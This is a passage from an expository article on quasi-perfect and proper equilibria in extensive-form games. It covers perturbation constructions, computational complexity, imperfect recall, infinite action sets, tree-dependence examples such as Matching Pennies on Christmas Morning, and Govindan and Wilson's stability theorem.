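$$\varepsilon^*=\tfrac12\,N^{-N-1}V^{-2N-1}.$$

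Solving at $\varepsilon^*$ shows which constraints bind, and these determine the solution for every smaller $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon^*$ is $5\times10^{-33}$ even when $N=V=10$. Miltersen and Sørensen call this algorithm impractical and prefer the symbolic simplex method, which may still take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

### Can perturbations find every quasi-perfect equilibrium?

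The minimum weights $\varepsilon^d$ can miss some quasi-perfect equilibria because they fix how likely a single mistake is relative to a combination of two. Gatti and colleagues show this with a two-player game. Player 1 chooses E, A or B, and if they choose A, they then choose C or D. Player 2 then chooses a or b without knowing whether player 1 played "A, then C", "A, then D" or B.

| Player 1's path | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
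|---|---|---|
| **E** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **A, then C** | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **A, then D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets at least 3 from "A, then C" if player 2 chooses a at least half the time, and every profile with these strategies is quasi-perfect. But when the mistakes "A, then D" and B have minimum weights of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon$, player 2 thinks B is more likely than "A, then D" and chooses b, and player 1 responds with E. We can recover the missing equilibria by lowering the minimum weight of B to $\varepsilon^2$. Player 2 is then indifferent and can choose a with any probability.

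Gatti and colleagues allow any positive minimum weights $\ell(\varepsilon,\sigma)$ for nonempty sequences that satisfy

$$\ell(\varepsilon,\sigma)\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ell(\varepsilon,\sigma c)}{\ell(\varepsilon,\sigma)}\to0$$

as $\varepsilon\to0$, where $\sigma c$ is $\sigma$ followed by one more action. (The empty sequence has weight 1.) They prove, for any number of players, that the quasi-perfect equilibria are exactly the limits of Nash equilibria in games with such minimum weights.

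In one direction, the second condition ensures that an action with positive probability in the limit has more than its minimum weight before the limit, so it must be optimal. In the other direction, the proof starts with a quasi-perfect equilibrium and a supporting family of trembles whose probabilities are ratios of polynomials in $\varepsilon$. It first replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^\eta$, where $\eta$ is the length of the longest sequence, to leave enough room between sequences for the ratio condition. It then sets the minimum for each sequence that ends in an unused action equal to that sequence's weight, and sets the minimums for the other sequences below their weights.

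Polynomials suffice as minimum weights in two-player games, but three-player games may require ratios of polynomials. Suppose player 1 trembles to B with probability $f(\varepsilon)$, and otherwise player 2 moves and trembles to D with probability $g(\varepsilon)$. After either tremble, player 3 has to guess which one occurred. Player 3 can mix only if the two are equally likely, which requires $(1-f)g=f$. If $f$ is a polynomial that goes to zero, the solution $g=f/(1-f)$ cannot be a polynomial.

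Quasi-proper equilibrium needs a more detailed perturbation, which Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Troels Bjerre Lund construct in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*. They use a permutahedron to restrict strategies at every information set. For example, at a set with three actions, one action receives most of the incoming weight and the other two receive different powers of $\varepsilon$, which are smaller at sets deeper in the tree. The swapping argument shows that better actions receive the larger weights. Every Nash equilibrium of this restricted game is $\varepsilon$-quasi-proper, which gives another existence proof for any number of players.

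If every information set has two actions, Hansen and Lund's constraints are the same as Miltersen and Sørensen's. Quasi-proper and quasi-perfect equilibria then coincide too, since an action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ has at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times the probability of the other. Ganzfried uses similar permutahedra but scales all the weights at an information set by the weight with which the player reaches it. This produces extensive-form proper equilibria, which refine Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibria rather than quasi-perfect equilibria.

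### How hard is it to find one?

Finding a quasi-perfect equilibrium is about as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, both problems are complete for a class called PPAD. Problems in this class reduce to following a path through an enormous graph from one known end to another, and "complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Lemke's path puts quasi-perfect equilibrium in PPAD. Hardness follows because every quasi-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng had shown that Nash equilibria are hard to find in two-player games given as payoff tables. For two-player zero-sum games, Ganzfried lists polynomial-time algorithms for quasi-perfect, quasi-proper and normal-form proper equilibrium, among others, and adds one for extensive-form proper equilibrium.

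With three or more players, the algebra is no longer linear and all the Nash equilibria may involve irrational probabilities, so an algorithm can only compute a profile close to an equilibrium. Etessami proves that computing a profile close to a quasi-perfect equilibrium is complete for $\mathrm{FIXP}_a$, the class of problems that reduce to approximating a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. Approximating an ordinary Nash equilibrium in this sense is also $\mathrm{FIXP}_a$-complete. It is easier to find an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile in which players may ignore payoff differences below some $\delta$, which is a PPAD-complete problem.

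An approximately correct profile may be far from every exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, first posted in 2025, shows that an $\varepsilon$-perfect profile can remain a fixed distance from every perfect equilibrium even when $\varepsilon$ is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. This can happen even in three-player payoff tables where everyone has the same payoffs. Such games are potential games, meaning that a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. Normal-form perfection and quasi-perfection coincide when everyone moves once and simultaneously, so a tiny $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee closeness to a quasi-perfect equilibrium either.

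Checking a proposed equilibrium can be harder than finding one. A search can stop at any equilibrium, but a check must determine whether some sequence of trembles supports a given profile. With two players, Gatti and colleagues' result about polynomial weights makes an existing polynomial-time test valid for quasi-perfection. With three players, checking is NP-hard, and for games given as payoff tables it remains NP-hard even if all three players have identical payoffs. The potential-games paper also shows that computing a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game has the same complexity as computing a pure Nash equilibrium. But step-by-step improvement can reach a pure Nash equilibrium quickly and take exponentially long to reach a perfect one, or the reverse.

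The difficulty with proper equilibria of game trees is the number of plans. A player with $d$ separate yes-or-no decisions has $2^d$ plans, and properness requires ranking them all. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues showed that computing a best reply in Kohlberg and Mertens's permutahedron is intractable in general. They then avoided this problem by ranking only single mistakes. The mistake that lowers the player's payoff least gets probability $\hat\varepsilon$, the next $\hat\varepsilon^2$ and so on, with $\hat\varepsilon$ much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

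For example, suppose three mistakes lower a player's payoff by 2, 3 and 6. Making the first two together lowers it by 5, so the plan with both should be more likely than the plan with the third alone. If the third lowers it by 4 instead, the plan with both should be less likely. In either case, the single mistakes can have probabilities $\hat\varepsilon$, $\hat\varepsilon^2$ and $\hat\varepsilon^3$. We can make the double mistake more likely by adding a little probability to it and to the faultless plan, and subtracting the same amount from each plan with just one of the two mistakes. This leaves the probability of each mistake unchanged. A full ranking of the plans is therefore always available, and the algorithm never has to write it down.

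Zhang and colleagues extended this idea to all trees with perfect recall and used it to prove that finding a proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players and $\mathrm{FIXP}_a$-complete for more. This settled a question that had been open for almost two decades. The method depends on the tree structure. If players may choose from arbitrary polytopes described by linear inequalities, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even for two players.

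### Existence inside a set of equilibria

Some solution concepts select sets of equilibria rather than single equilibria. By van Damme's theorem, such a set contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium if it contains a proper equilibrium of the normal form.

Every essential component of Nash equilibria contains a proper equilibrium. A component is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria, and its index is an integer that measures how robust it is. A component is essential if its index is nonzero, which means that its fixed points can't all disappear under a small change in the players' best replies. Restricting the players to permutahedra with a small $\varepsilon$ is such a change, so the restricted game has an equilibrium near the component. These equilibria are $\varepsilon$-proper, and their limits as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0 are proper equilibria inside the component. Every game has an essential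 component because the indices of its components add up to 1.

Stable sets are robust to a narrower kind of perturbation, which gives every plan a small minimum probability. In Kohlberg and Mertens's version, a stable set is a minimal set such that every game perturbed in this way has an equilibrium near it. Such a set need not contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson noted in 2006 that Kohlberg and Mertens had given an example of a stable set that does not contain even a sequential equilibrium.

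The trouble is that backward induction needs perturbations that match the equilibrium itself. To find an $\varepsilon$-proper profile, we want a rule that takes an equilibrium of a perturbed game and returns minimum probabilities that rank the plans by their payoffs there. If the rule ever returns the perturbation we started with, that equilibrium is $\varepsilon$-proper. (When plans tie, the rule has to allow a convex set of perturbations, as in Myerson's proof.)

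Having an equilibrium for every perturbation doesn't ensure that a continuous rule from equilibria to perturbations will ever return the perturbation it started with. Suppose the perturbations are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the nearby equilibria form two separate pieces, the first covering perturbations from 0 to 1/2 and the second covering those from 1/2 to 1. A rule that returns 1 on the first piece and 0 on the second is continuous because the pieces don't touch, but it never returns the number it started with.

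Mertens's reformulation strengthens the requirement by adding a fixed-point property: every continuous rule must, at some point, return the perturbation it started from. Govindan and Wilson explain that this property puts an $\varepsilon$-proper profile near the set for every $\varepsilon$, and hence a proper equilibrium in the set. Every Mertens-stable set therefore contains a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game tree. The fixed-point property fails in Kohlberg and Mertens's problematic examples.

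### When players forget

Without perfect recall, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Hillas and Kvasov adapt a zero-sum example from Kuhn. A fair coin decides whether player 1 or player 2 chooses between In and Out. Player 1 loses 1 if player 1 chooses Out and wins 1 if player 2 chooses Out. After In, player 1 chooses S or D without remembering who chose In. With S, player 1 wins 2 if player 1 chose In and loses 2 if player 2 did. D reverses these payoffs.

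| Player 1's plan | Player 2 plans In | Player 2 plans Out |
|---|---|---|
| **In, S** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **In, D** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Out, S** | −1.5 | 0 |
| **Out, D** | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 uses a behaviour strategy that chooses In with probability $p$ and S with probability $s$. Player 1 then expects

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac12-2s\right)\ \text{against In},\qquad p\left(2s-\tfrac12\right)\ \text{against Out}.$$

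These can't both be positive, so player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 or less whenever player 1 uses a behaviour strategy. But whatever player 2 does, at least one of the plans (In,S) and (Out,D) gives player 1 at least 0.375. Player 1 would therefore gain by deviating from any supposed equilibrium in behaviour strategies, so none exists. In the only equilibrium in mixed strategies, player 1 uses (In,S) with probability 1/4 and (Out,D) with probability 3/4, while player 2 plans In with probability 3/4. This equilibrium correlates player 1's two choices, which no behaviour strategy can do.

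The agent normal form has equilibria in behaviour strategies, but here they are not Nash equilibria of the original game. In one of them, both players plan In and player 1 plans S, although player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching to (Out,D).

Van Damme's proof doesn't extend to such games. Changing S to D helps player 1 if player 2 chose In but hurts player 1 if player 1 chose In, so we can't correct the choice in one case without affecting the other.

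Hillas and Kvasov redefine quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium for players who can coordinate their choices across information sets. They look for equilibria in mixed strategies when no path meets the same information set twice, and in probability distributions over behaviour strategies otherwise. The second case needs behaviour strategies because a fixed plan must make the same choice each time a path meets the same information set. For example, an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits can't use a fixed plan to leave at the second, but leaving with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. With perfect recall, the new definitions give the same equilibria as the old ones.

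### Infinitely many actions

The existence proofs also need finitely many actions. If a player can choose any number between 0 and 1, no probability distribution gives every choice positive probability, so completely mixed strategies don't exist. Using a fine grid of actions and then taking a limit can fail, as Myerson and Reny (2020) show in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*.

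In one example, chance picks $\theta=1$ with probability 1/4 or $\theta=2$ with probability 3/4, while player 1 picks a number $x$ from 0 to 1 without knowing $\theta$. Player 2 sees only $x^\theta$ and guesses $\theta$. Player 2 wants to be right, and player 1 wants the guess to be 1.

Suppose player 1 can choose only from a finite grid whose largest number below 1 is 0.75. Player 2 can see 0.75 only if $x=0.75$ and $\theta=1$, because the square root of 0.75, about 0.866, isn't on the grid. By choosing 0.75, player 1 can therefore make player 2 guess 1 at least a quarter of the time. Myerson and Reny show that player 1 gets exactly 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, and therefore in every quasi-perfect equilibrium, of every such grid game, however fine the grid. In the continuous game, player 1 could instead choose 0.866, which produces the signal 0.75 when $\theta=2$. Player 2 then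 can't infer from the signal that $\theta=1$, and player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

Myerson and Reny instead perturb the infinite game itself. They use a generalised sequence in which every available action eventually has positive probability, though not all at the same time. They must also perturb chance moves, since otherwise players would attribute every surprise to someone's deviation. At each stage, every player must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best conditional payoff after any signals that have positive probability. The strategies may not converge as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so they take limits of the probabilities over outcomes and prove that these limits exist for a large class of games.

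In ordinary finite games, their method gives exactly the outcomes of sequential equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee admissibility. It allows the vanishing payoff losses that quasi-perfection rules out.

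## Different trees with the same reduced normal form

Every quasi-perfect equilibrium projects to a normal-form perfect equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium of a table is equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium in each tree with that table. An equilibrium that is normal-form perfect but not proper is quasi-perfect in at least one tree, the one in which all players move once and simultaneously. It may be quasi-perfect in some other trees with the same table and not in others.

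Until we come to mixtures, two trees have the same normal form if their tables differ only in duplicate plans.

### One table, two trees

Van Damme's 1991 book has a game with three rows, which Hillas uses to show the problem.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **BD** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **T** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **BU** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In van Damme's tree, player 1 first chooses T or B, and then chooses U or D if the first choice was B. D ends the game. After T or U, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 chose.

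The profile (BD;R) is quasi-perfect in this tree. Suppose player 1 trembles to T with probability 0.0001 at the first move and to U with probability 0.01 at the second. If player 2 gets to move, BU is about 100 times as likely as T, so R is optimal. Player 1 gets 2 from D and nothing from U. T gives only slightly more than 1, because player 2 almost always answers with R. So B followed by D is optimal too, and stays optimal if we replace the two trembles with $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon$ and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero.

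Hillas draws the game differently. Player 1 first decides whether to play BD, and if not, chooses between T and BU. Player 2 then moves with the same information as before. The payoff table is the same, but T and BU are now actions at the same information set, where T gives player 1 a payoff of at least 1 and BU gives 0. In an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile, BU therefore has probability at most $\varepsilon$ at that information set. Player 2 must play L once $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, so T gives player 1 almost 4. The only quasi-perfect equilibrium of this tree is (T;L).

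The trees differ only in the order in which player 1 rules out options. This matters because quasi-perfection ranks actions at a single information set and does not restrict the relative likelihood of mistakes at different ones. In van Damme's tree, T and U are mistakes at different information sets, so the worse mistake can be more likely. Properness ranks complete plans, and T is better than BU for player 1 whatever player 2 does. An $\varepsilon$-proper profile therefore makes BU at most $\varepsilon$ times as likely as T, and (BD;R) is not proper.

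### Matching pennies with a gift

It would be easy to dismiss (BD;R) as an artefact of an odd tree. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, give a more natural example, called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may openly give her another penny as a gift. Alice's winnings, which are Bob's losses, are:

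| | Alice guesses right | Alice guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gift** | 2 | 1 |
| **No gift** | 1 | 0 |

Bob shouldn't give the gift, and without it both players should choose heads and tails with equal probability. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Alice always guesses heads if Bob gives the gift anyway.

To support it, let Bob give the gift with probability 0.01 after hiding heads and 0.0001 after hiding tails. He hides heads with probability $1.01/2.01$, or about 0.502, which makes heads and tails equally likely when there is no gift. After a gift, heads is about 101 times as likely as tails, so Alice is right to guess heads. Bob loses at least a penny if he gives the gift and half a penny on average if he doesn't, so he is right not to give it.

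Guessing heads every time is still foolish. If Bob has hidden tails, Alice ends up with one penny, whereas tossing a coin after any gift would guarantee her an average of 1.5. Her guess also depends on the strange assumption that Bob is far more likely to give a gift by mistake when he has hidden heads than when he has hidden tails. If she is going to guess heads, the gift costs him two pennies in the first case and only one in the second.

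Properness rules this out. Suppose that in an $\varepsilon$-proper profile Alice guesses heads after a gift with probability $g$. The plan "heads, gift" costs Bob $1+g$, and "tails, gift" costs him $2-g$. If $g>1/2$, "heads, gift" costs more, so Bob uses it at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as "tails, gift". Alice then does better by guessing tails, so $g$ must be close to 0, which contradicts $g>1/2$. The same argument rules out $g<1/2$, so Alice guesses heads after a gift with probability exactly 1/2.

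Quasi-proper equilibrium does not help here because it is the same as quasi-perfect equilibrium when every information set has two actions. Bob's two possible gifts occur at different information sets, so neither concept compares them.

The foolish guess is no longer quasi-perfect if we redraw the tree so that Bob decides about the gift before hiding the penny. The reduced table is unchanged, but ordinary matching pennies is now a subgame after the gift, with a penny added to Alice's winnings. In that subgame's only equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability.

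This matters to people who write game-playing programs. The game-theory software Gambit returned the foolish strategy, and Miltersen and Sørensen's algorithm for quasi-perfect equilibria may return it too. Zhang and colleagues recommend always aiming for a proper equilibrium, since it is no harder to compute in the worst case, up to polynomial factors.

Properness can have surprising consequences even when nothing is hidden. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's games, player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. A good reply costs player 2 nothing. A bad reply costs player 2 a payoff of 1 after U or 2 after D, and player 1 receives whatever player 2 loses. D looks tempting, and it is quasi-perfect, as are U and every mixture of the two. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 plays U with probability 2/3. A bad reply to U costs player 2 $\Pr(U)$ on average, and a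 bad reply to D costs $2\Pr(D)$. If these weren't equal, player 2 would make the costlier mistake far less often, and player 1 would want to switch to the other move. (Miltersen and Sørensen's method also shows that, in every proper equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, the first player opens in the middle square with probability 1/13.)

### One sequence for every tree

In each of these games, some redrawing of the tree eliminates the equilibrium that isn't proper. Hillas knew of no published example where this failed, so one might conjecture that an equilibrium is proper exactly when it is quasi-perfect in every tree with the same table. He proved a version of this conjecture that holds the trembles fixed as well as the equilibrium.

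By the theorem, an equilibrium $\sigma$ of a table is proper if and only if a single sequence $\sigma^t$ of completely mixed profiles, converging to $\sigma$, supports it in every tree with that table. The sequence supports $\sigma$ in a tree if, for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, some behaviour profile equivalent to $\sigma^t$ is $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect once $t$ is large enough.

Van Damme's proof gives one direction, because it uses the same $\varepsilon$-proper profiles in every tree. For the other direction, Hillas uses the sequence to build a tree in which to test that same sequence.

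We pass to a subsequence along which all the conditional probabilities of a player's plans converge. Let $S_n^0$ contain the plans of player $n$ that keep positive probability in the limit. Let $S_n^1$ contain those that keep positive probability in the limit conditional on $n$ not using a plan from $S_n^0$, and so on until no plans are left. In the limit, each group is infinitely more likely than the next.

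Now consider a tree in which nobody observes anyone else's choices. Player $n$ first decides whether to use a plan from $S_n^0$. If so, $n$ picks one of them. If not, $n$ decides whether to use a plan from $S_n^1$, and so on through the groups. For large $t$, under the behaviour profile equivalent to $\sigma^t$, a player who reaches a group stops there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The player then picks each plan in the group with probability at least $\sqrt\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

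If this profile is $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect, every action with probability above $\varepsilon$ is optimal. Player $n$ must then be indifferent between the plans in a group and must like them at least as much as any plan in a later group. A worse plan is therefore always in a later group than a better one. Given that $n$ has reached the better plan's group, the worse plan has probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the better plan has probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt\varepsilon$. Their ratio is at most

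$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt\varepsilon}=\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. This is the condition for a proper equilibrium.

In the three-row game, the trembles that supported (BD;R) make BU much more likely than T. The groups are then {BD}, {BU} and {T}, so in the test tree player 1 chooses between BU and T after rejecting BD. The trembles fail the test because they give BU almost all the probability at that choice, although T is better.

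(Half of the theorem also holds for Selten's concept. If one sequence supports an equilibrium as extensive-form perfect in every tree with the same table, that equilibrium is proper. The converse is false, and in some games no equilibrium passes this test.)

### When each tree has its own sequence

The theorem doesn't settle the original conjecture, which would let the supporting sequence vary from tree to tree. Hillas refutes the conjecture with this game:

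| | V | Z | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The equilibrium in question is (A;V). We denote the probabilities of plans $B$, $C$, $D$, $W$, $X$ and $Y$ by $b$, $c$, $d$, $w$, $x$ and $y$. To show that (A;V) isn't proper, we suppose that $\varepsilon$-proper profiles converge to it.

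Since player 1 almost always plays A, player 2 does better with W or X than with Y. So $y\le\varepsilon w$ and $y\le\varepsilon x$. For player 1, B is better than C by $w-y$ and better than D by $x-y$. Both differences are positive, so $c\le\varepsilon b$ and $d\le\varepsilon b$. For player 2, Z is then better than V, because the difference between them is

$$b-c-d>0.$$

So V has probability at most $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that player 2's strategy converges to V.

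This argument works only if Y is rarer than both W and X. A tree can enforce either comparison by making player 2's last decision a choice between Y and W or between Y and X, but quasi-perfection never enforces both. One such tree, the W-or-Y tree, starts with player 2 choosing between V, Z and "other". After "other", player 2 decides whether to play X and, if not, chooses between W and Y. Player 1, who sees none of this, decides whether to play A and, if not, chooses between B, C and D.

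Let player 2's trembles have probabilities of order $\varepsilon$ for W, $\varepsilon^2$ for Y and $\varepsilon^4$ for X. Y is a rare mistake at the last decision, as quasi-perfection requires, but it is still far more common than X. Player 1 now ranks the plans A, D, B, C, from best to worst, so we can give D, B and C the probabilities $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, player 2's expected payoffs are:

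| V | W | Z | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0 |

V is the best plan, W is the best one after "other", and W is better than Y at the last decision. So every choice that player 2 makes with high probability is optimal. The same is true of player 1, and (A;V) is quasi-perfect in this tree. (Hillas ranks X above Z for player 2, whereas these payoffs put Z above X. The construction works anyway, because it only needs X to be rarer than Y.)

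If we swap W and X in the tree, the last decision is between X and Y. The trembles, with W and X swapped and C and D swapped, support (A;V) in this tree.

No single sequence works in both trees. In the W-or-Y tree, a supporting sequence must make Y much rarer than W, which makes B better than C. If X were more likely than Y, B would also be better than D. Player 1 would then rarely choose C or D over B, and player 2 would prefer Z to V. A supporting sequence therefore needs $x\le y<w$ in this tree and $w\le y<x$ in the X-or-Y tree.

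To cover every possible tree, Hillas first hides each player's moves from the other. This shouldn't affect which equilibria are quasi-perfect, though the paper leaves the proof to the reader. Hillas then finds a decision where player 2 has, for the last time, a real choice that includes Y, ignoring V and Z. If W is still available there but X isn't, the trembles are like those for the W-or-Y tree, with every departure that leads to X much rarer than any path to Y. If X is available but W isn't, W and X swap roles. If both are available, either choice works. Player 1's probabilities already respect player 1's full ranking of the plans, so van Damme's argument covers any tree for player 1.

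Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997) announce in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?* that the proper profiles of a table are exactly those that are quasi-perfect in all of its trees, a result close to Hillas's theorem. (A;V) would contradict this if each tree could have its own sequence of trembles. But they explain the result by saying that properness requires optimality along a supporting sequence, and Hillas describes an earlier version of their theorem as slightly weaker than the one with a fixed sequence. So they probably mean a fixed sequence.

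### Adding a mixture as a move

A proper equilibrium stays proper if redrawing the tree only adds or removes duplicate plans in the table, but it may not if the redrawing also adds a mixture of existing plans as a new plan.

Govindan and Wilson (2006) show this with a game in which R and C take turns choosing whether to stop or continue.

| Path | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| R stops | 1 | 0 |
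| R continues, C stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue, then R stops | 3 | 0 |
| Both continue, R continues again, C stops | 0 | 4 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

Let D be the plan of stopping at the first opportunity, d the plan of stopping at the second, and a the plan of never stopping. The reduced table is:

| | C: D | C: d | C: a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R: D** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **R: d** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
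| **R: a** | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

By backward induction, C would stop at the last move, so R would stop at the third, C at the second and R at the first. The only quasi-perfect equilibrium projects to (D;D). In the other Nash equilibria, R plays D, and C plays D with probability at least 2/3. In those that are normal-form perfect, C never plays a.

For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, let $x(\delta)$ be the mixed strategy in which R plays D with probability $1-\delta$, d with probability $\delta/4$ and a with probability $3\delta/4$. We add $x(\delta)$ to the tree as a move. If R doesn't stop at once, R can either choose $x(\delta)$ and let chance carry out the mixture, or continue as before. C can't tell which R has done. The new plan gives both players the same payoffs as a mixture R already had, so deleting plans that are redundant in this sense restores the original table.

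Suppose C gets the move. If R is playing in person, R will stop at the next opportunity, so C gets 0 by continuing. If chance is playing for R, R's plan is now d with probability 1/4 and a with probability 3/4, so C expects 3 from continuing. C gets 2 by stopping, so C is indifferent when the probability that chance is playing is 2/3.

For C to believe this, R must mix between $x(\delta)$ and continuing in person after declining to stop. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that C stops at once. R is indifferent when

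$$1-\delta+\tfrac34\,\delta(1-\alpha)=3(1-\alpha),$$

and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha(\delta)=\frac{8+\delta}{12-3\delta}.$$

No other sequential equilibrium exists. If R were sure to choose $x(\delta)$ after declining to stop, C would continue, and R would rather play in person. If R were sure to play in person, C would stop, and R would rather choose $x(\delta)$. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and at least one exists, so the expanded tree also has exactly one quasi-perfect equilibrium.

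| $\delta$ | Probability that R chooses $x(\delta)$ after declining to stop | Probability that C stops at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 17/21 ≈ 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |

R always stops at the start because stopping gives R a payoff of 1 and declining gives less (4/7 when $\delta=1/2$, for example). C's probability of stopping goes from 2/3 to 1 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, without reaching either endpoint.

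So no single equilibrium of the original table is the projection of a quasi-perfect equilibrium in all these trees, because C must stop with probability 1 in the original tree but with probability exactly 17/21 at $\delta=1/2$. The same problem arises for proper equilibria. In the original table, (D;D) is the only proper equilibrium, because a is always worse for R than d and R must therefore play a much less often than d. The expanded table must also have a proper equilibrium, and by van Damme's theorem it must correspond to the tree's only quasi-perfect equilibrium, so adding a redundant row changes which equilibrium is proper.

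### Why solutions have to be sets

A solution that satisfies backward induction and ignores redundant plans has to contain more than one equilibrium. In this game it must contain the equilibrium with $\alpha(\delta)$ for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If it is closed, it must also contain the limits at 2/3 and 1, which gives the whole set of normal-form perfect equilibria.

The loss is limited because R stops immediately in all of these equilibria, so they predict the same outcome and differ only in what C would have done. More generally, Govindan and Wilson (2025) point out that a tree with generic payoffs has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, so all equilibria in a connected set have the same outcome.

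It isn't obvious that $x(\delta)$ should count as irrelevant, though. R could toss a private coin in the original tree, but nothing would bind R to the result. If the coin came up "never stop" and C continued, R would want to stop at the next opportunity and collect 3. In the expanded tree, chance continues on R's behalf, so R can commit. Govindan and Wilson acknowledge the tension, since refinements of this kind are supposed to rule out equilibria that depend on commitments missing from the tree. They respond by requiring backward induction in the expanded tree too, where the option to commit is explicit. They also regard indifference to redundant strategies as a cornerstone of decision theory. Someone who thinks the tree contains strategic information missing from the table has a reason to disagree.

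### The 2006 theorem

Govindan and Wilson's theorem in that paper is about refinements, which are rules that assign to each game one or more closed, nonempty sets of Nash equilibria. The theorem applies to refinements that satisfy two assumptions.

The first assumption, Invariance, is that the selected sets don't depend on redundant plans. If two games have the same table after we delete all plans equivalent to mixtures of other plans, every set selected in one game must be equivalent to a set selected in the other.

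The second, Strong Backward Induction, uses the paired bounds that Govindan and Wilson place on trembles at each information set. For every sequence of these bounds in which all of them go to zero, the selected set must contain a limit of quasi-perfect profiles that obey them. Different sequences may lead to different equilibria in the set. Ordinary quasi-perfection, by contrast, needs only one suitable sequence of trembles.

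The theorem is that if a refinement satisfies both assumptions, every set it selects has an equilibrium near it in each game obtained by adding small trembles to the normal form. Such a set is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, except that it need not be minimal.

With two players, the proof uses the same device as the example. Let $\tau_n$ be any completely mixed strategy for player $n$. We want to show that the selected set survives small trembles towards $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. We build a tree in which each player first decides whether to commit to $\tau_n$ and, if not, chooses an ordinary plan. The commitment must have probability at least $\delta$, and non-optimal plans may have total probability at most of order $\delta^2$, so almost every mistake in this tree is a use of $\tau_n$.

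The commitments are redundant, so by Invariance the set selected in the new tree is equivalent to the one selected in the original game. By Strong Backward Induction, that set contains a limit of quasi-perfect profiles that obey the bounds. If we discard the mistakes that are negligible compared with $\tau_n$, each player $n$ mixes best replies with a small probability of $\tau_n$. The resulting profile is an equilibrium of the game with trembles towards $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and it lies near the selected set.

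With more than two players, payoffs are no longer linear in the opponents' joint trembles, and a tremble that matters may change direction as it shrinks. Govindan and Wilson break such a tremble into several mixed strategies of decreasing likelihood. They give each player a chain of opportunities to commit to these strategies, and they bound other mistakes tightly enough that they don't affect the comparison.

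The stopping game shows that the converse is false. Its smallest stable set consists of the two equilibria in which R plays D and C plays D with probability 1 or 2/3, and d otherwise. Suppose R trembles to d and a. C does better by stopping if d is more likely than a, and by waiting if a is more likely. When d is more likely, there is an equilibrium near (D;D). When a is more likely, R has to play d deliberately just often enough to make C indifferent, and R will do this only if C stops with probability 2/3. So the pair is stable, but a refinement that satisfies both assumptions can't select it, because it doesn't include the equilibrium with probability 17/21 that backward induction requires when $\delta=1/2$.

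Mertens's stable sets have both properties. In the stopping game, the Mertens-stable set is the whole segment from 2/3 to 1.

An anonymous referee showed that the theorem remains true for two-player games if we replace quasi-perfection with normal-form perfection in Strong Backward Induction. For two-player games with generic payoffs and perfect information, where both players always know all earlier moves, a refinement selects only stable sets if it satisfies Invariance and every set it selects contains a proper equilibrium.

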